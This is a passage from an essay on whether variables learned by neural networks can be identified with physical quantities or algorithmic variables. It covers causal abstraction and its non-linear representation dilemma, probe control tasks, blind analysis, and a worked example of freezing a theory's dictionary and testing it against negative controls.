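We can't determine from a network's predictions which variables it should use. One part of the network, E, turns frames into variables, and another part, D, turns those variables into a prediction. If we apply any invertible function g after E and undo it before D, the prediction is D(g⁻¹(g(E(frames)))), which equals D(E(frames)). The variables are now g(E(frames)) instead of E(frames), but every prediction is the same.

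Chen and colleagues' simulated single pendulum provides an example. For a rod half a metre long, with angle θ in radians and angular velocity u in radians per second, the law of motion is

dθ/dt = u, du/dt = −29.4 sin θ.

Now replace u by q = u + θ³. Nothing is lost, because u is q − θ³. The law becomes

dθ/dt = q − θ³, dq/dt = −29.4 sin θ + 3θ²(q − θ³).

A network using θ and q would predict every swing as accurately as one using θ and u. Someone who compared q with the pendulum's velocity and energy would find some correlation but no good match, much as the Columbia group did with its two unnamed variables.

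Some pairs of familiar quantities do not fully specify a system's state. Zhang and Lipson suggest kinetic and potential energy as an alternative pair for the single pendulum, but these are the same whether it swings to the left or to the right. Four different states can share the same two energies, so no decoder could produce the right image from them.

Columbia Engineering reported that the program found the same number of variables each time it was restarted, but the variables themselves differed. Its announcement used the phrase "alternative physics". We would expect this result if the networks had found one theory in many notations. If each set of four variables is complete, any set can be translated exactly into any other, and into angles and velocities.

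Such translations can't alter the number of variables or a pendulum's natural frequency. For small swings, the terms with θ³ and θ² above are negligible, and both versions of the law give √29.4, or 5.4 radians per second. In *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos*, Huang, Cho and Chen (2024) found that the variables from the 2021 method often jump between one frame and the next, which makes it impossible to calculate rates of change reliably. They trained new networks with a penalty on jumps, and also required the variables to spread out, since a network could otherwise avoid jumps by giving every state nearly the same values. From the smoother variables they calculated resting states and natural frequencies, and compared these with mechanics without having to name the variables. Smoothness can't be used to choose the names, however, because q is as smooth as u.

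Zhang and Lipson looked for smooth variables that also obey simple laws, and report that the resulting variables correlate better with the quantities physicists use. Preferring simple laws would favour u over q. But unfamiliar variables can obey the simplest laws, as with the arctangent that made a vibrating spring appear to move uniformly.

### Planetary angles and forces between particles

Two earlier attempts to name learned variables had succeeded, and both had narrowed the choice beforehand. Iten, Metger and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*, gave a network called SciNet the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth. It had to summarise them in two variables and predict the directions in later weeks. From one week to the next, it could change each variable only by adding a constant. It was trained on 3,665 simulated weekly observations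 covering Copernicus's lifetime.

Seen from Earth, Mars sometimes reverses its course against the stars, but the angles of Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun grow steadily, by about 6.9° and 3.7° a week. Iten and colleagues plotted the two learned variables against these angles and found that each variable was a linear combination of the two angles. A linear map has few adjustable numbers, so a good fit over thousands of observations is decent evidence for the match.

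The restriction to adding constants does not fully explain the linear fit. Mars's angle minus 0.53 times Earth's stays constant as the planets move, so a variable would still grow steadily if any function of that difference were added to it. The network evidently did not add one, perhaps because training tends to favour simple functions. The success also depended on circular orbits. The real Mars runs up to about 11° ahead of or behind a steadily moving planet, so a variable that grows steadily would not be its true angle as seen from the Sun.

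Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, looked for forces. Their network calculates a list of numbers, called a message, for each pair of particles, adds up the messages that reach a particle, and works out its acceleration from the sum. The researchers supplied positions, velocities, masses and charges. After training, they fitted the most variable message components with a linear combination of the true force components. The table gives R², the share of the messages' variation that the fit explains, for particles moving in a plane:

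| Force | 100 components | 2 components | 100 components, with a penalty on large messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between charges | 0.016 | 0.947 | 0.004 |
| Falling as 1/r | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Falling as 1/r² | 0.004 | 0.993 | 0.990 |
| Springs | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A network whose messages have 100 unrestricted components can predict accelerations even when those messages look nothing like forces. When the messages have only two components, one for each dimension of the plane, they match the forces almost perfectly. The paper describes the messages of all its restricted networks as highly correlated with the forces, but its figures for charges under the penalty are close to zero in both two and three dimensions. A fourth version, with a different kind of penalty, scored between 0.19 and 0.88.

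The close fits have an explanation in the way the network adds messages. Forces on a particle add up, and so do messages. Suppose a message M(F) depends only on the force F, and the sum of the messages determines the total force and nothing else. Then M(F₁) + M(F₂) has to be the same for every pair of forces with the same total, including the pair F₁ + F₂ and zero. Hence

M(F₁) + M(F₂) = M(F₁ + F₂) + M(0).

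The only continuous functions that satisfy this are linear functions plus a constant. Cranmer and colleagues speak of rotations of the true force, but the argument also allows stretching. If messages have more components than forces, the extra components can carry anything that the rest of the network ignores, and the argument fails. Even with two components, the messages could equally have been accelerations (forces divided by the receiving particle's mass), because the network has that mass as an input.

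### What identifiability theorems require

Mathematicians call variables identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine them, apart from harmless changes such as reordering and rescaling. The best-known assumption is that the variables are statistically independent, so that knowing one gives no information about another. Iten and colleagues made this assumption for a damped pendulum, and their network stored the frequency and the damping in separate variables.

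Whether independence is enough to identify the variables depends on which maps are allowed. Imagine two independent variables, each spread evenly between −1 and 1, so that their values fill a square. Turning the square by 45° makes a diamond. At the diamond's right-hand corner the vertical coordinate has to be zero, so the new coordinates are not independent, and we can tell that the originals have been mixed. This test fails if both variables follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, because with equal spreads they form a round cloud that looks the same from every angle. In 1994 Pierre Comon proved more generally that if the mixing is linear and at most one of the independent variables is normal, the data determine the variables up to order, sign and scale.

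If the mixing can be nonlinear, independence again fails to determine the variables. One can stretch each of the two evenly spread variables until it follows a normal distribution, and then rotate the cloud of points by any angle. The new variables are independent and invertible functions of the old ones, but each mixes both. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen published this kind of non-uniqueness result in 1999. Independence alone therefore can't explain why SciNet separated frequency from damping, and something else in the training method must have favored that separation.

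Later theorems show that identifiability can be restored with extra information, such as knowing that the data come from several different conditions. Suppose that under a second condition one variable's spread doubles while the other's stays the same. The round cloud becomes an oval whose axes line up with the original variables. Under suitable technical assumptions, enough variation of this kind determines the variables up to their order and a separate stretching of each. An experimenter with a pendulum could get such data by changing one thing at a time, but a single video of a fire does not provide it.

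### Orbits without Newton's force

Since 2025, researchers have asked more directly whether networks that predict well have learned the theory a physicist would use. In *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025) trained many copies of a network from different random starting points and compared the theories the copies learned. As the training data covered more physical systems, the copies tended to converge, though they sometimes formed distinct groups. On textbook problems, each copy learned either a Hamiltonian description, which uses positions and momenta, or a Lagrangian one, which uses positions and velocities. The Lagrangian description carried over better to less standard problems.

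This looks more encouraging than the Columbia restarts, where the variables differed every time. But Fu and colleagues built their networks around Hamiltonian and Lagrangian mechanics, which limited the copies to the same few possible theories. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that a differently built network would also agree. The split between the two groups is also less serious than it sounds, because for a single particle, converting one description into the other only requires multiplying or dividing by the mass.

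In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict planetary orbits, which it did very accurately. They then trained it a little further on a small set of examples in which the correct output was the force on the planet at each point of its path. They reasoned that a network that already represents motion in Newton's way should need few examples to predict forces correctly elsewhere. Its predictions were wrong, and when they searched for a formula that described the predicted forces, they found a nonsensical law.

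The test has an advantage over earlier ones because nobody has to find a variable inside the network and name it. Force is agreed on as the quantity, and the test examines how the network extends it to new cases. A failure shows that force is not easy to get from what the network has learned, but the predicted orbits may still obey Newton's law. A planet's acceleration follows from three successive positions, so an astronomer could calculate the right force from the predictions if they are accurate enough.

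*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why the forces fail to appear even in a transformer trained on 20 billion tokens and as large as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. It contrasts Kepler's geometric description of orbits with Newton's account of what causes them and, as its title indicates, looks to inductive biases, the preferences that come from a network's design and training.

For one planet orbiting a fixed star, Kepler's and Newton's descriptions make the same predictions and differ only in their variables. In a plane, four numbers specify the planet's state. Newton's mechanics uses two for position and two for velocity. Kepler's description uses the size, elongation and orientation of the ellipse, and how far round it the planet has travelled. Unless the orbit is a perfect circle, each set determines the other. Three of Kepler's numbers never change and the fourth can be defined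 so that it grows at a constant rate, so a network that only has to predict the rest of the orbit has little need for forces. If there is a second planet, the ellipse slowly changes and the simple law for Kepler's variables no longer holds, whereas Newton's description only needs another force.

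## Neural networks that can be matched to any algorithm

Researchers who compare a network's variables with angles or forces usually look for a correlation. A stricter test, based on the theory of causal abstraction, changes a value inside the network and checks whether the output changes as it should. In this theory, a network carries out an algorithm if a map links the network's internal states to the algorithm's variables so that changing a variable in the algorithm and making the matching change in the network lead to the same output. The map is a dictionary, and the result again depends on which maps are allowed. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, with no restriction on the map, any network that meets a few mild conditions matches any algorithm for the same task. They also made untrained networks pass the test in practice.

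### A network with two hidden numbers

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, explain the test with a tiny network that computes logical AND, which is true only if both inputs are 1. From inputs x₁ and x₂ the network calculates two hidden numbers,

h₁ = x₁ cos 20° − x₂ sin 20° and h₂ = x₁ sin 20° + x₂ cos 20°,

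and it answers "true" if their sum exceeds 1.8.

| x₁, x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | False |
| 0, 1 | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0.60 | False |
| 1, 0 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 1.28 | False |
| 1, 1 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | True |

The obvious algorithm stores the first input in a variable V₁ and the second in V₂, then checks whether both are true. Suppose the dictionary matches V₁ with h₁ and V₂ with h₂. We can test this match with an interchange intervention, running the network on the input 0, 1 but replacing h₁ with the value it has for the input 1, 1. In the algorithm, V₁ becomes true and V₂ is already true, so the answer should be "true". In the network, the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer is "false". The other 15 ways of taking h₁ from one input and h₂ from another agree with the algorithm. The interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of such swaps on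 which the network and algorithm agree, is therefore 15/16, or 94%.

An alignment map is an invertible function that we apply to the hidden numbers before the swap and undo afterwards. Here, rotating the pair (h₁, h₂) back by 20° gives x₁ and x₂. If we swap these and then undo the rotation, all 16 cases agree. Geiger and colleagues' method, distributed alignment search, finds such rotations automatically by adjusting them until the network's answers after swaps match the algorithm's. It found rotations with 100% accuracy for networks trained on two harder tasks.

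### A perfect match made from a table

The same network can also be matched to a quite different algorithm, which first computes V, which is true if the two inputs differ, and then answers "true" if x₁ is 1 and V is false. This algorithm computes AND correctly, but neither h₁ nor h₂ stands for V.

An unrestricted map can still produce a perfect match. Suppose it gives the four states in the table the codes (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4), in order, and the first number in each code stands for V. Swapping first numbers creates 12 new pairs. One is (4, 3), which takes V from the input 1, 1 and everything else from the input 1, 0. The algorithm's answer is then "true", because V is false and x₁ is 1. The inverse map can therefore send (4, 3) to an unused hidden state with a sum above 1.8, such as h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 1. If it also sends each of the other 11 pairs to its own unused state with the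 right answer, the accuracy is 100%.

No linear map can do this. For the input 1, 0, the sum is 1.28. Taking V from 0, 0 or from 1, 1 should change the answer to "true", so each must raise the sum by more than 0.52. With a linear map, taking V from 0, 1 raises the sum by the total of those two increases, so the answer would again be "true". But V is true for 0, 1, and the algorithm's answer is "false".

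Sutter and colleagues prove that a table of this kind exists for much larger networks, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as sentences and digital images can.
- Different inputs produce different states in every layer, so the network loses no information about them.
- For each possible output, every layer has some state that leads to it.
- The network has room for the algorithm, with one unit for each variable in the right order and at least one spare unit in every layer.
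- The network gives the right answer for every input.

The proof first chooses codes in which each number alone identifies the state it came from, as in the example. Any mixture of codes therefore contains enough information to calculate the algorithm's answer. The inputs can be listed, so the mixtures can be too. A continuum of hidden states leads to each answer, so there is always an unused one to assign to each mixture. The resulting map is a list of pairs, much like the relation in Newman's objection to Russell.

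The last assumption restricts "any algorithm" to algorithms that give the same outputs as the network. The second assumption is less restrictive than it looks. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights satisfy it with probability 1, if we ignore the rounding of numbers in a computer.

### Equal pairs

A map may be impossible to find even if it exists in theory, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps. Their first task, which Geiger and colleagues had used, presents four lists of four numbers. The network should output "true" if the first two lists are equal and the last two are equal, or if neither pair is equal, and "false" otherwise. A network with three hidden layers of 16 units learned to do this with over 99% accuracy.

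The researchers compared three classes of maps. The narrowest assigns whole neurons to variables. The second allows rotations and reflections, which are linear. The third uses a reversible neural network, which can be run backwards to recover its input. Its complexity grows with the number and width of its layers. The researchers trained each map on 1.28 million interventions and tested it on 10,000 new ones.

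For an algorithm that computes the two equalities separately and then compares them, the neuron maps generally did worst. As in the earlier work, linear maps did well in the first layers but much worse in the third. With the non-linear map, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. From the linear results alone, one could infer that the equalities are easy to find early in the network and become hard to reach later.

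The most complex map also reached over 80% on an untrained network with random weights, where guessing gives about 50%. As training went on, simpler maps gradually caught up.

A third algorithm, which copies the first list and does everything else in one step, stayed near 50% with every class of maps. The theorem's map was apparently too complicated to learn. When fitted to 1,000 interventions, the non-linear map matched over 99% of them, but when fitted to the full 1.28 million, it matched at most 55%. The network still contained the information, since no two of 1.28 million inputs produced the same state. But training had made the states very similar for inputs that agreed on both equalities. In the third layer, the closest such pair was about 45 times closer than the closest pair that disagreed on at least one equality, which probably makes it hard to distinguish first lists with a map.

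### Who received the mango

In the second task, a language model completes a sentence that introduces two people, say Juana and Kristi, and breaks off after "Kristi gave it to". The correct continuation is "Juana". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second, and it outputs the other name.

Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of language models available at many stages of training. The models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but those with 31 million and 70 million did not. Yet with a non-linear map, the algorithm matched untrained models of every size tested with 100% accuracy. The two smaller models matched it less well after training than before.

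For the model with 410 million parameters, which began to manage the task at about training step 3,000, the results depended on the map as follows:

| Map | Before training | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-linear, 8 layers | Near perfect | Near perfect throughout | Near perfect |
| Non-linear, 4 layers | Near perfect | Dips at step 1,000 | Near perfect |
| Non-linear, 1 or 2 layers | Imperfect | Improves | Perfect |
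| Linear | Poor | Roughly follows the model's own accuracy | Near perfect |

An untrained model can score 100% because the test counts only runs with an intervention. After the swap, the inverse map produces the state that the rest of the model receives. If the map has computed who gave the mango to whom from the first half of the model, it can produce a state that makes the second half answer "Juana". The model only has to preserve the words of the sentence and be capable of producing either name. Running it without interventions would show that it can't do the task.

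The researchers describe the theorem's map as an extreme form of overfitting because it depends on exact knowledge of every state. They acknowledge that their trained maps nevertheless worked on unseen data, and leave open why. The maps probably learned the task themselves. The lists of numbers in the equality task are random, so a map that scores over 80% on new lists has learned something general about equality, even though the untrained network has not. In the language task, the maps learned something narrower, since their accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training.

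### Too narrow and too wide

If linear maps avoid the theorem, the simplest remedy is to allow only those, but this would miss any information that a network stores non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites an example from Róbert Csordás and colleagues, who trained small networks to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks store a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's size, and a linear map cannot separate the two. The 2025 paper reports no known case of a large pretrained language model storing a causal variable non-linearly. This is only weak support for starting with linear maps, because most searches have used them.

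A linear map can fail because the researcher is looking for the wrong variable. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the moves of Othello games and needed non-linear methods to read the colour of each piece from the network's internal states. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found that linear methods could read whether each piece belonged to the player about to move. Black and white swap roles at every turn, so anyone who knows whose move it is can convert one description into the other.

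A narrow class of maps may miss a variable that the network uses, while a wide class finds variables that the map itself has built. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and they see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. They advise using linear maps when there is reason to think the features of interest are linear, and otherwise weighing accuracy against complexity case by case.

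Linear maps can mislead too. Geiger and colleagues' second harder task was to judge whether one sentence implies another when they differ in a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". A rotation matched a language model perfectly to an algorithm with one variable for whether the first word implies the second. But that part of the model turned out to hold separate records of the two words. The relation could be worked out from them, but the model had not stored it there as a single fact. In the network for equal pairs, by contrast, the researchers could not split the stored equalities into records of the items compared.

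*Parasite Features* (2026) describes a more serious failure, in which a linear map combines causally unrelated features to imitate the variable the researcher is looking for. In one test, a map that combined a rotation with a further linear transformation made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. The algebra suggests that this can happen because a rotation reads a value and writes its replacement along the same direction in the space of hidden numbers, while a general linear map can read along one direction, here gender, and write along another, here grammatical number. Rotations alone failed to recover meaningful variables in tasks that needed more flexible maps, so the dilemma also arises among linear maps.

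### Control tasks for probes

Researchers had faced the same problem with probes, small models trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's internal states. A powerful probe may succeed because it has learned the task itself, even if the network doesn't represent the property. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed measuring this by also training the probe on meaningless labels.

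For parts of speech, a control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so "dog" might always be 7. The network can't have learned these labels, because the researchers made them up afterwards, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised each word's label. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Suppose one probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on random labels, while a simpler one scores 96% and 70%. The first is more accurate on parts of speech, but its selectivity is only 5 points, compared with 26 for the second, so the second probe's success is better evidence about the network.

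Selectivity depends on the control as well as the probe. A control that assigns random labels to words measures how well a probe memorises words, but a probe could instead learn a rule, as the maps for equal pairs seem to have done. An untrained network is a more suitable negative control for such a map. In the Pythia experiment, the eight-layer map scores about the same before and after training, so we can infer almost nothing from its success about what the model learned. The linear map's score rises with the model's ability, which is evidence that training made the variable accessible to a simple map. Sutter and colleagues lean towards this reading but say they cannot justify it formally. They also note that the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so the map may have learned part of the task itself.

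Other proposals from the work on probes take a probe's complexity into account. In 2020, Tiago Pimentel (one of Sutter's co-authors) and others suggested that researchers report the best accuracy at each level of complexity instead of choosing one probe. Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed in the same year to count the bits needed to convey the labels to someone who has the network's states, including the bits needed to describe the probe. A table like the one for AND would do badly by this measure, since it needs an entry for every swap. But the result still depends on how researchers measure complexity, and Sutter and colleagues consider the debate about probes unresolved.

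### Replies to the theorem

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* accepts the theorem and connects it with an older argument. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 objected that, on a loose definition of computation, almost any physical object carries out any computation, because someone can pair the object's successive states with the steps of a program. David Chalmers and others answered that the object's parts must also have the right causes and effects, including in situations that don't actually occur. The theorem strengthens the objection because its maps meet causal conditions of this kind.

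The paper replies that carrying out an algorithm is a minimal condition and doesn't make the algorithm a good explanation. It argues that even a contrived map gives perfect control over the network, because anyone who has the map can change one variable and get the output the algorithm predicts. That is true, but in the AND example the control comes from the table. The swap that produces (4, 3) gives the answer "true" only because whoever wrote the table assigned that pair to a state with that answer.

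The more useful part of the reply is that a map is worth having if it helps to predict what the network will do with inputs that nobody used to build the map. If we explain a child's ability to tell whether two pairs of pictures are alike in the same way by saying that the child compares each pair and then compares the results, we expect the child to succeed with new kinds of pictures, such as arrows. If the child fails with arrows, the explanation was wrong or too broad. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* cites work by Jing Huang and colleagues, who used only linear maps and could predict a model's behaviour on altered versions of a task where other methods may fail.

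The same paper overstates how hard it is to find contrived maps. It reports that reversible networks could not learn them, which was true for the algorithm that copies the first list. But for the separate equalities and the mango sentences, reversible networks learned highly accurate maps, even for untrained models. In the mango sentences, those maps did not work for new names.

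## How to fix the dictionary before the limit is checked

The new names in the mango sentences were a fair test of the non-linear maps because nobody could adjust the maps to suit them. A theory's dictionary can face the same kind of test if someone writes it down, and stops adjusting it, before comparing the theory with the laws it should recover. One procedure is:

1. Before calculating any limit, write and date each entry, with its units and the range in which it should hold. Record the small parameter and what stays fixed.
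2. Name the allowed maps and count the constants that anyone may adjust.
3. Choose the entries using one established law, freeze them, and test them on held-out laws and in other limits.
4. Ask a second person to build a dictionary without seeing the first one or any results.
5. Put negative controls through the same steps and report how often they pass.
6. Log every revision and test it on something that played no part in it.

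### Why the order matters

Suppose a wrong theory has a 5% chance of passing a limit check by luck under any one dictionary. If someone tries 20 independent dictionaries, the chance that at least one passes is 64% (1 − 0.95^20). If the paper reports only the dictionary that passed, readers will think the chance of a lucky pass was 5%. Similar dictionaries tend to pass or fail together, so 20 small variations on one entry count as fewer than 20 independent tries, but nobody can tell how many fewer without a record of them.

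Checking a second law helps only if the dictionary stays fixed. Suppose a theorist tries 200 dictionaries on two laws at once, and each dictionary has a 5% chance of matching each law by luck. Any one dictionary then has a 0.25% chance of matching both, and there is a 39% chance that at least one of the 200 does. If the theorist instead picks a dictionary using the first law and then freezes it, it has a 5% chance of matching the second law by luck, no matter how many dictionaries were tried on the first.

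### A dictionary for an invented theory

Take an invented theory that describes strands of wire by two pure numbers, p and q. It has two postulates:

- In each strand, p = k sinh q, where k is a constant of that strand. The function sinh q is (e^q − e^(−q))/2, which is close to q when q is small and grows much faster when q is large.
- Strands joined end to end have the same q, and their p's add. Strands side by side have the same p, and their q's add.

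The theory should give back Ohm's law at small currents. The theorist has a strand with a resistance of 2 ohms and writes this dictionary:

| Known quantity | Expression | Unit and instrument | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 10q | Amperes, ammeter | 0.01 to 1 A |
| Voltage | p | Volts, voltmeter | 0.02 to 2 V |
| Heat given off per second | 10k(cosh q − 1) | Watts, calorimeter | Up to 2 W |

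The small parameter is q². The strand's length, thickness and temperature stay fixed, and so does k. Agreement means a difference of at most 0.5%. The only change an entry may make to an expression is to multiply it by a positive constant. The two held-out laws are Joule's law (heat per second equals voltage times current) and the junction rule (the current in a lead equals the sum of the currents in the branches it feeds).

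The heat entry comes from a comparison with a spring. The work needed to stretch a spring is the area under a graph of force against distance, and k(cosh q − 1) is the area under a graph of p against q. The theorist multiplies this area by 10 because p is in volts, q is in units of 10 amperes, and a volt times an ampere is a watt.

Together, the theory and this dictionary have two adjustable constants, k and the 10 in the current entry. (A constant in the voltage entry would be redundant, because doubling it and halving k would change no prediction.) For small q, the resistance is k/10, so k must be 20 to give 2 ohms. But a factor of 100 with k = 200 would give the same resistance, so Ohm's law at small currents can't determine both constants. The theorist chose 10 partly because it passes the check against Ohm's law. At 1 ampere, q is 0.1 and p is 2.0033, which is 0.17% above the 2 volts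 given by Ohm's law. With a factor of 5, the difference would have been 0.67%, which is too much.

### Half the heat

With the entries fixed, the theorist checks Joule's law. At 1 ampere the strand should give off 2.00 watts, but the heat entry gives 1.00. The prediction is still half the right value at smaller currents, so the dictionary fails. If the theorist had given the heat entry its own constant, a factor of 2 would have gone into it at the start and hidden the mistake.

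Meanwhile, a colleague has received the two postulates and the list of instruments, but not the first dictionary or any heat readings. The colleague's entries for current and voltage are the same, but the entry for heat is 10pq. So anyone who compares the two dictionaries can see that the heat entry is in doubt before looking at the calorimeter. The log now reads:

| Version | Heat entry | Where it came from | Next test | Result |
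|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10k(cosh q − 1) | Comparison with a spring | Joule's law at 1 A | Half the right value |
| 2 | 20k(cosh q − 1) | Version 1, doubled to fit | Energy balance at 10 A | 7.6% too low |
| 3 | 10pq | The colleague's dictionary | Energy balance at 10 A | Exact |

Version 2 satisfies Joule's law at small currents, but this does not count in its favor because the theorist doubled the entry to get that result. The next test lies outside the original range, which the theorist also has to record in the log. At 10 amperes p is 23.5 volts, so the supply delivers 235 watts. A strand at a steady temperature has to give off all of this as heat, but version 2 accounts for only 217 watts.

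Version 3 is the right entry, but its success doesn't support the theory. It is the current entry multiplied by the voltage entry, so it would yield Joule's law whatever the relation between p and q. Once the theorist adopts it, Joule's law is no longer a held-out law.

The remaining check is the junction rule, which the dictionary's entry for current obeys because the q's of strands side by side add. The theory's second postulate is so close to this rule that the check mainly tests the entry, but it also excludes a tempting alternative. If the current were 10 sinh q, Ohm's law would hold exactly at every current. But two strands side by side, each with q = 0.5, would then carry 5.2 amperes each, while the lead, where q is 1, would carry 11.8 amperes, over an ampere more than the strands combined. The allowed maps had already ruled out this alternative.

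A different limit shows that "small current" has to mean a small current per strand, so the small parameter has to use that current rather than the total. A cable of 100 strands side by side can carry 100 amperes and still obey Ohm's law to within 0.17%, because each strand carries only 1 ampere. In a single strand, 100 amperes would require about 220,000 volts, but Ohm's law predicts 200 volts.

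### Hiding the answer

The theorist could have avoided the embarrassment over the heat entry by looking at the calorimeter reading first and doubling the entry at once. To prevent this, physicists use blind analysis, which hides part of the data or the result until the analysis is complete. Klein and Roodman describe an early case in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*. In 1932 Frank Dunnington measured the electron's charge-to-mass ratio, the quantity Bucherer had measured in 1908. He asked his machinist to set the angle between the electron source and the detector close to, but not exactly, 340°. Dunnington couldn't calculate the ratio without the exact angle, so he couldn't favour corrections that moved it towards the value he expected.

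Later experimenters hid other information. A group at Irvine that was testing Newton's law of gravity knew one of its test masses only to within 1% until it had finished the analysis, and someone outside the group kept the exact figure. Researchers on the KTeV experiment, which studied the decay of particles called kaons, had a computer add a secret number to their result and either reverse its sign or leave it unchanged. The possible reversal also hid which way each correction moved the answer.

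The evidence that experimenters need such precautions is suggestive but not strong. Four measurements of the speed of light between 1930 and 1940 differed from the modern value by about 17 kilometres per second. One explanation is that investigators look for errors until their result is close to the accepted value, then stop. Klein and Roodman compared more than 80 measurements of four quantities, such as the lifetime of the neutron, with the averages published before each measurement and with the modern values. A standard measure of scatter, which should be about 83 if the stated errors are right, was 131 around the earlier averages and 250 around the modern values, so the measurements were closer to what people already believed. Klein and Roodman point out that shared errors in technique could also produce this pattern.

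Blinding seems to have ended one group's claims to have found free quarks. According to *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016), Luis Alvarez noticed that the group had corrected its raw data in several ways and had chosen which runs to accept. He suggested a blind analysis, and the group published no further results on free quarks.

The same method works for a dictionary. The colleague can multiply all the heat readings by a secret number between 0.2 and 5 before the theorist sees them. The theorist can then check that heat grows as the square of the current, but can't see that the entry is half what it should be. Two people working on separate dictionaries can receive different secret numbers, so neither can learn from the other's results. Klein and Roodman recommend this for rival teams within an experiment. The teams can later switch to a common secret number and compare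 their work without learning the answer.

Complete blinding may be impractical if a theory has only a few known laws to recover. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) describes partial blinding, which particle physicists sometimes use. They settle the analysis using an agreed share of the early data, then apply it unchanged to the rest and leave that share out of the final result. Similarly, researchers fixing a dictionary can decide in advance which laws to use openly and not count those laws as successes.

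### Evidence that has already done its work

The rule against counting them has a long history in philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* describes predictivism as the view that evidence confirms a theory more strongly if the theory predicted it than if someone built the theory to fit it. But it seems strange for the date of a discovery to matter. Astronomers knew of the anomaly in Mercury's orbit decades before general relativity explained it in 1915, and that explanation still counts as important support for the theory.

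John Worrall answers that a fact can't support a theory if someone used it to construct the theory or to set one of its free constants. Mercury's orbit passes this test for general relativity, because the theory has no adjustable constant that Einstein could have set to give 43 arcseconds. Fossils can't support the creationist claim that God made the rocks with whatever fossils we find in them, because the claim takes its content from those fossils.

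In the theory of strands, the theorist used the resistance of 2 ohms to set k, so recovering 2 ohms is no achievement. The nearly constant resistance between 0.01 and 1 ampere is a slightly better result, though the theorist used some of that information too in choosing the factor of 10. On Worrall's view, the dates in the log matter only because they show what the theorist had used by the time of each test, which is hard to reconstruct from memory.

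Philosophers still dispute whether a theory that predicts facts is better supported than one built to fit them. The case for equal support is weaker for dictionaries, because the false formula mv³/c, Campbell's metal and the uniformly moving spring all show how easily a dictionary can be made to fit a law that its author already knows.

### Charging for length

Counting constants is a crude way to measure the freedom in a dictionary, because it leaves out the choice of expressions. Counting bits, as Voita and Titov did for probes, is a finer measure. Jorma Rissanen proposed this approach in 1978 as minimum description length. The best hypothesis is the one that needs the fewest bits in total to write down both the hypothesis and the data with its help.

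Suppose the theorist has 100 voltage readings, each with three digits. A three-digit number takes about 10 bits, so listing them all takes about 1,000. If each dictionary entry must be one of 16 expressions agreed in advance, it takes 4 bits to specify. Two entries, plus the factor of 10 and the value of k, take 28 bits in total. If the predicted voltages are right except for small errors in the last digit, correcting them might take 2 bits per reading. The total is then 228 bits, far fewer than the plain list needs. A table that gives the right voltage for every value of q also fits perfectly, but it takes the same 1,000 bits as the plain list.

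The same accounting applies to the 20 lucky dictionaries. Specifying one of 20 dictionaries takes 4.3 bits. Passing a check that wrong dictionaries pass one time in 20 also provides 4.3 bits of evidence, so the choice cancels all the evidence from the pass.

The weakness of this method is that how complex an entry counts as depends on the list of permitted expressions. If the arctangent is on the list, the entry that made a vibrating spring move uniformly counts as simple. The list therefore needs a date as well.

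### Theories that ought to fail

The theorist's remaining success is Ohm's law at small currents. To find out how much that is worth, replace the first postulate with eight others that have nothing to recommend them. At most one of the nine can be right. The table gives the results under three rules for the dictionary:

| Postulate | Voltage at 1 A against Ohm's law | Factor of 10 fixed | Factor adjustable | Any increasing function |
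|---|---|---|---|---|
| k sinh q (the theory) | 0.17% high | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| k sin q | 0.17% low | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| k tan q | 0.33% high | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| k tanh q | 0.33% low | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| k(e^q − 1) | 5.2% high | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| k ln(1 + q) | 4.7% low | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| kq², kq³ or k√q | No constant resistance at small currents | Fail | Fail | Pass |

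Three of the eight controls pass under the strictest rule, five if the theorist may adjust the factor (200 works for both extra controls), and all eight if an entry may be any increasing function. Even the strictest pass is therefore weak evidence. Almost any smooth curve through zero looks straight over a short enough range. The check shows that Ohm's law doesn't rule the theory out. To support the theory against its rivals, someone would have to measure the voltage at larger currents. At 10 amperes, it should be 17.5% above Ohm's law if the postulate is k sinh q, and 16% below if the postulate is k sin q.

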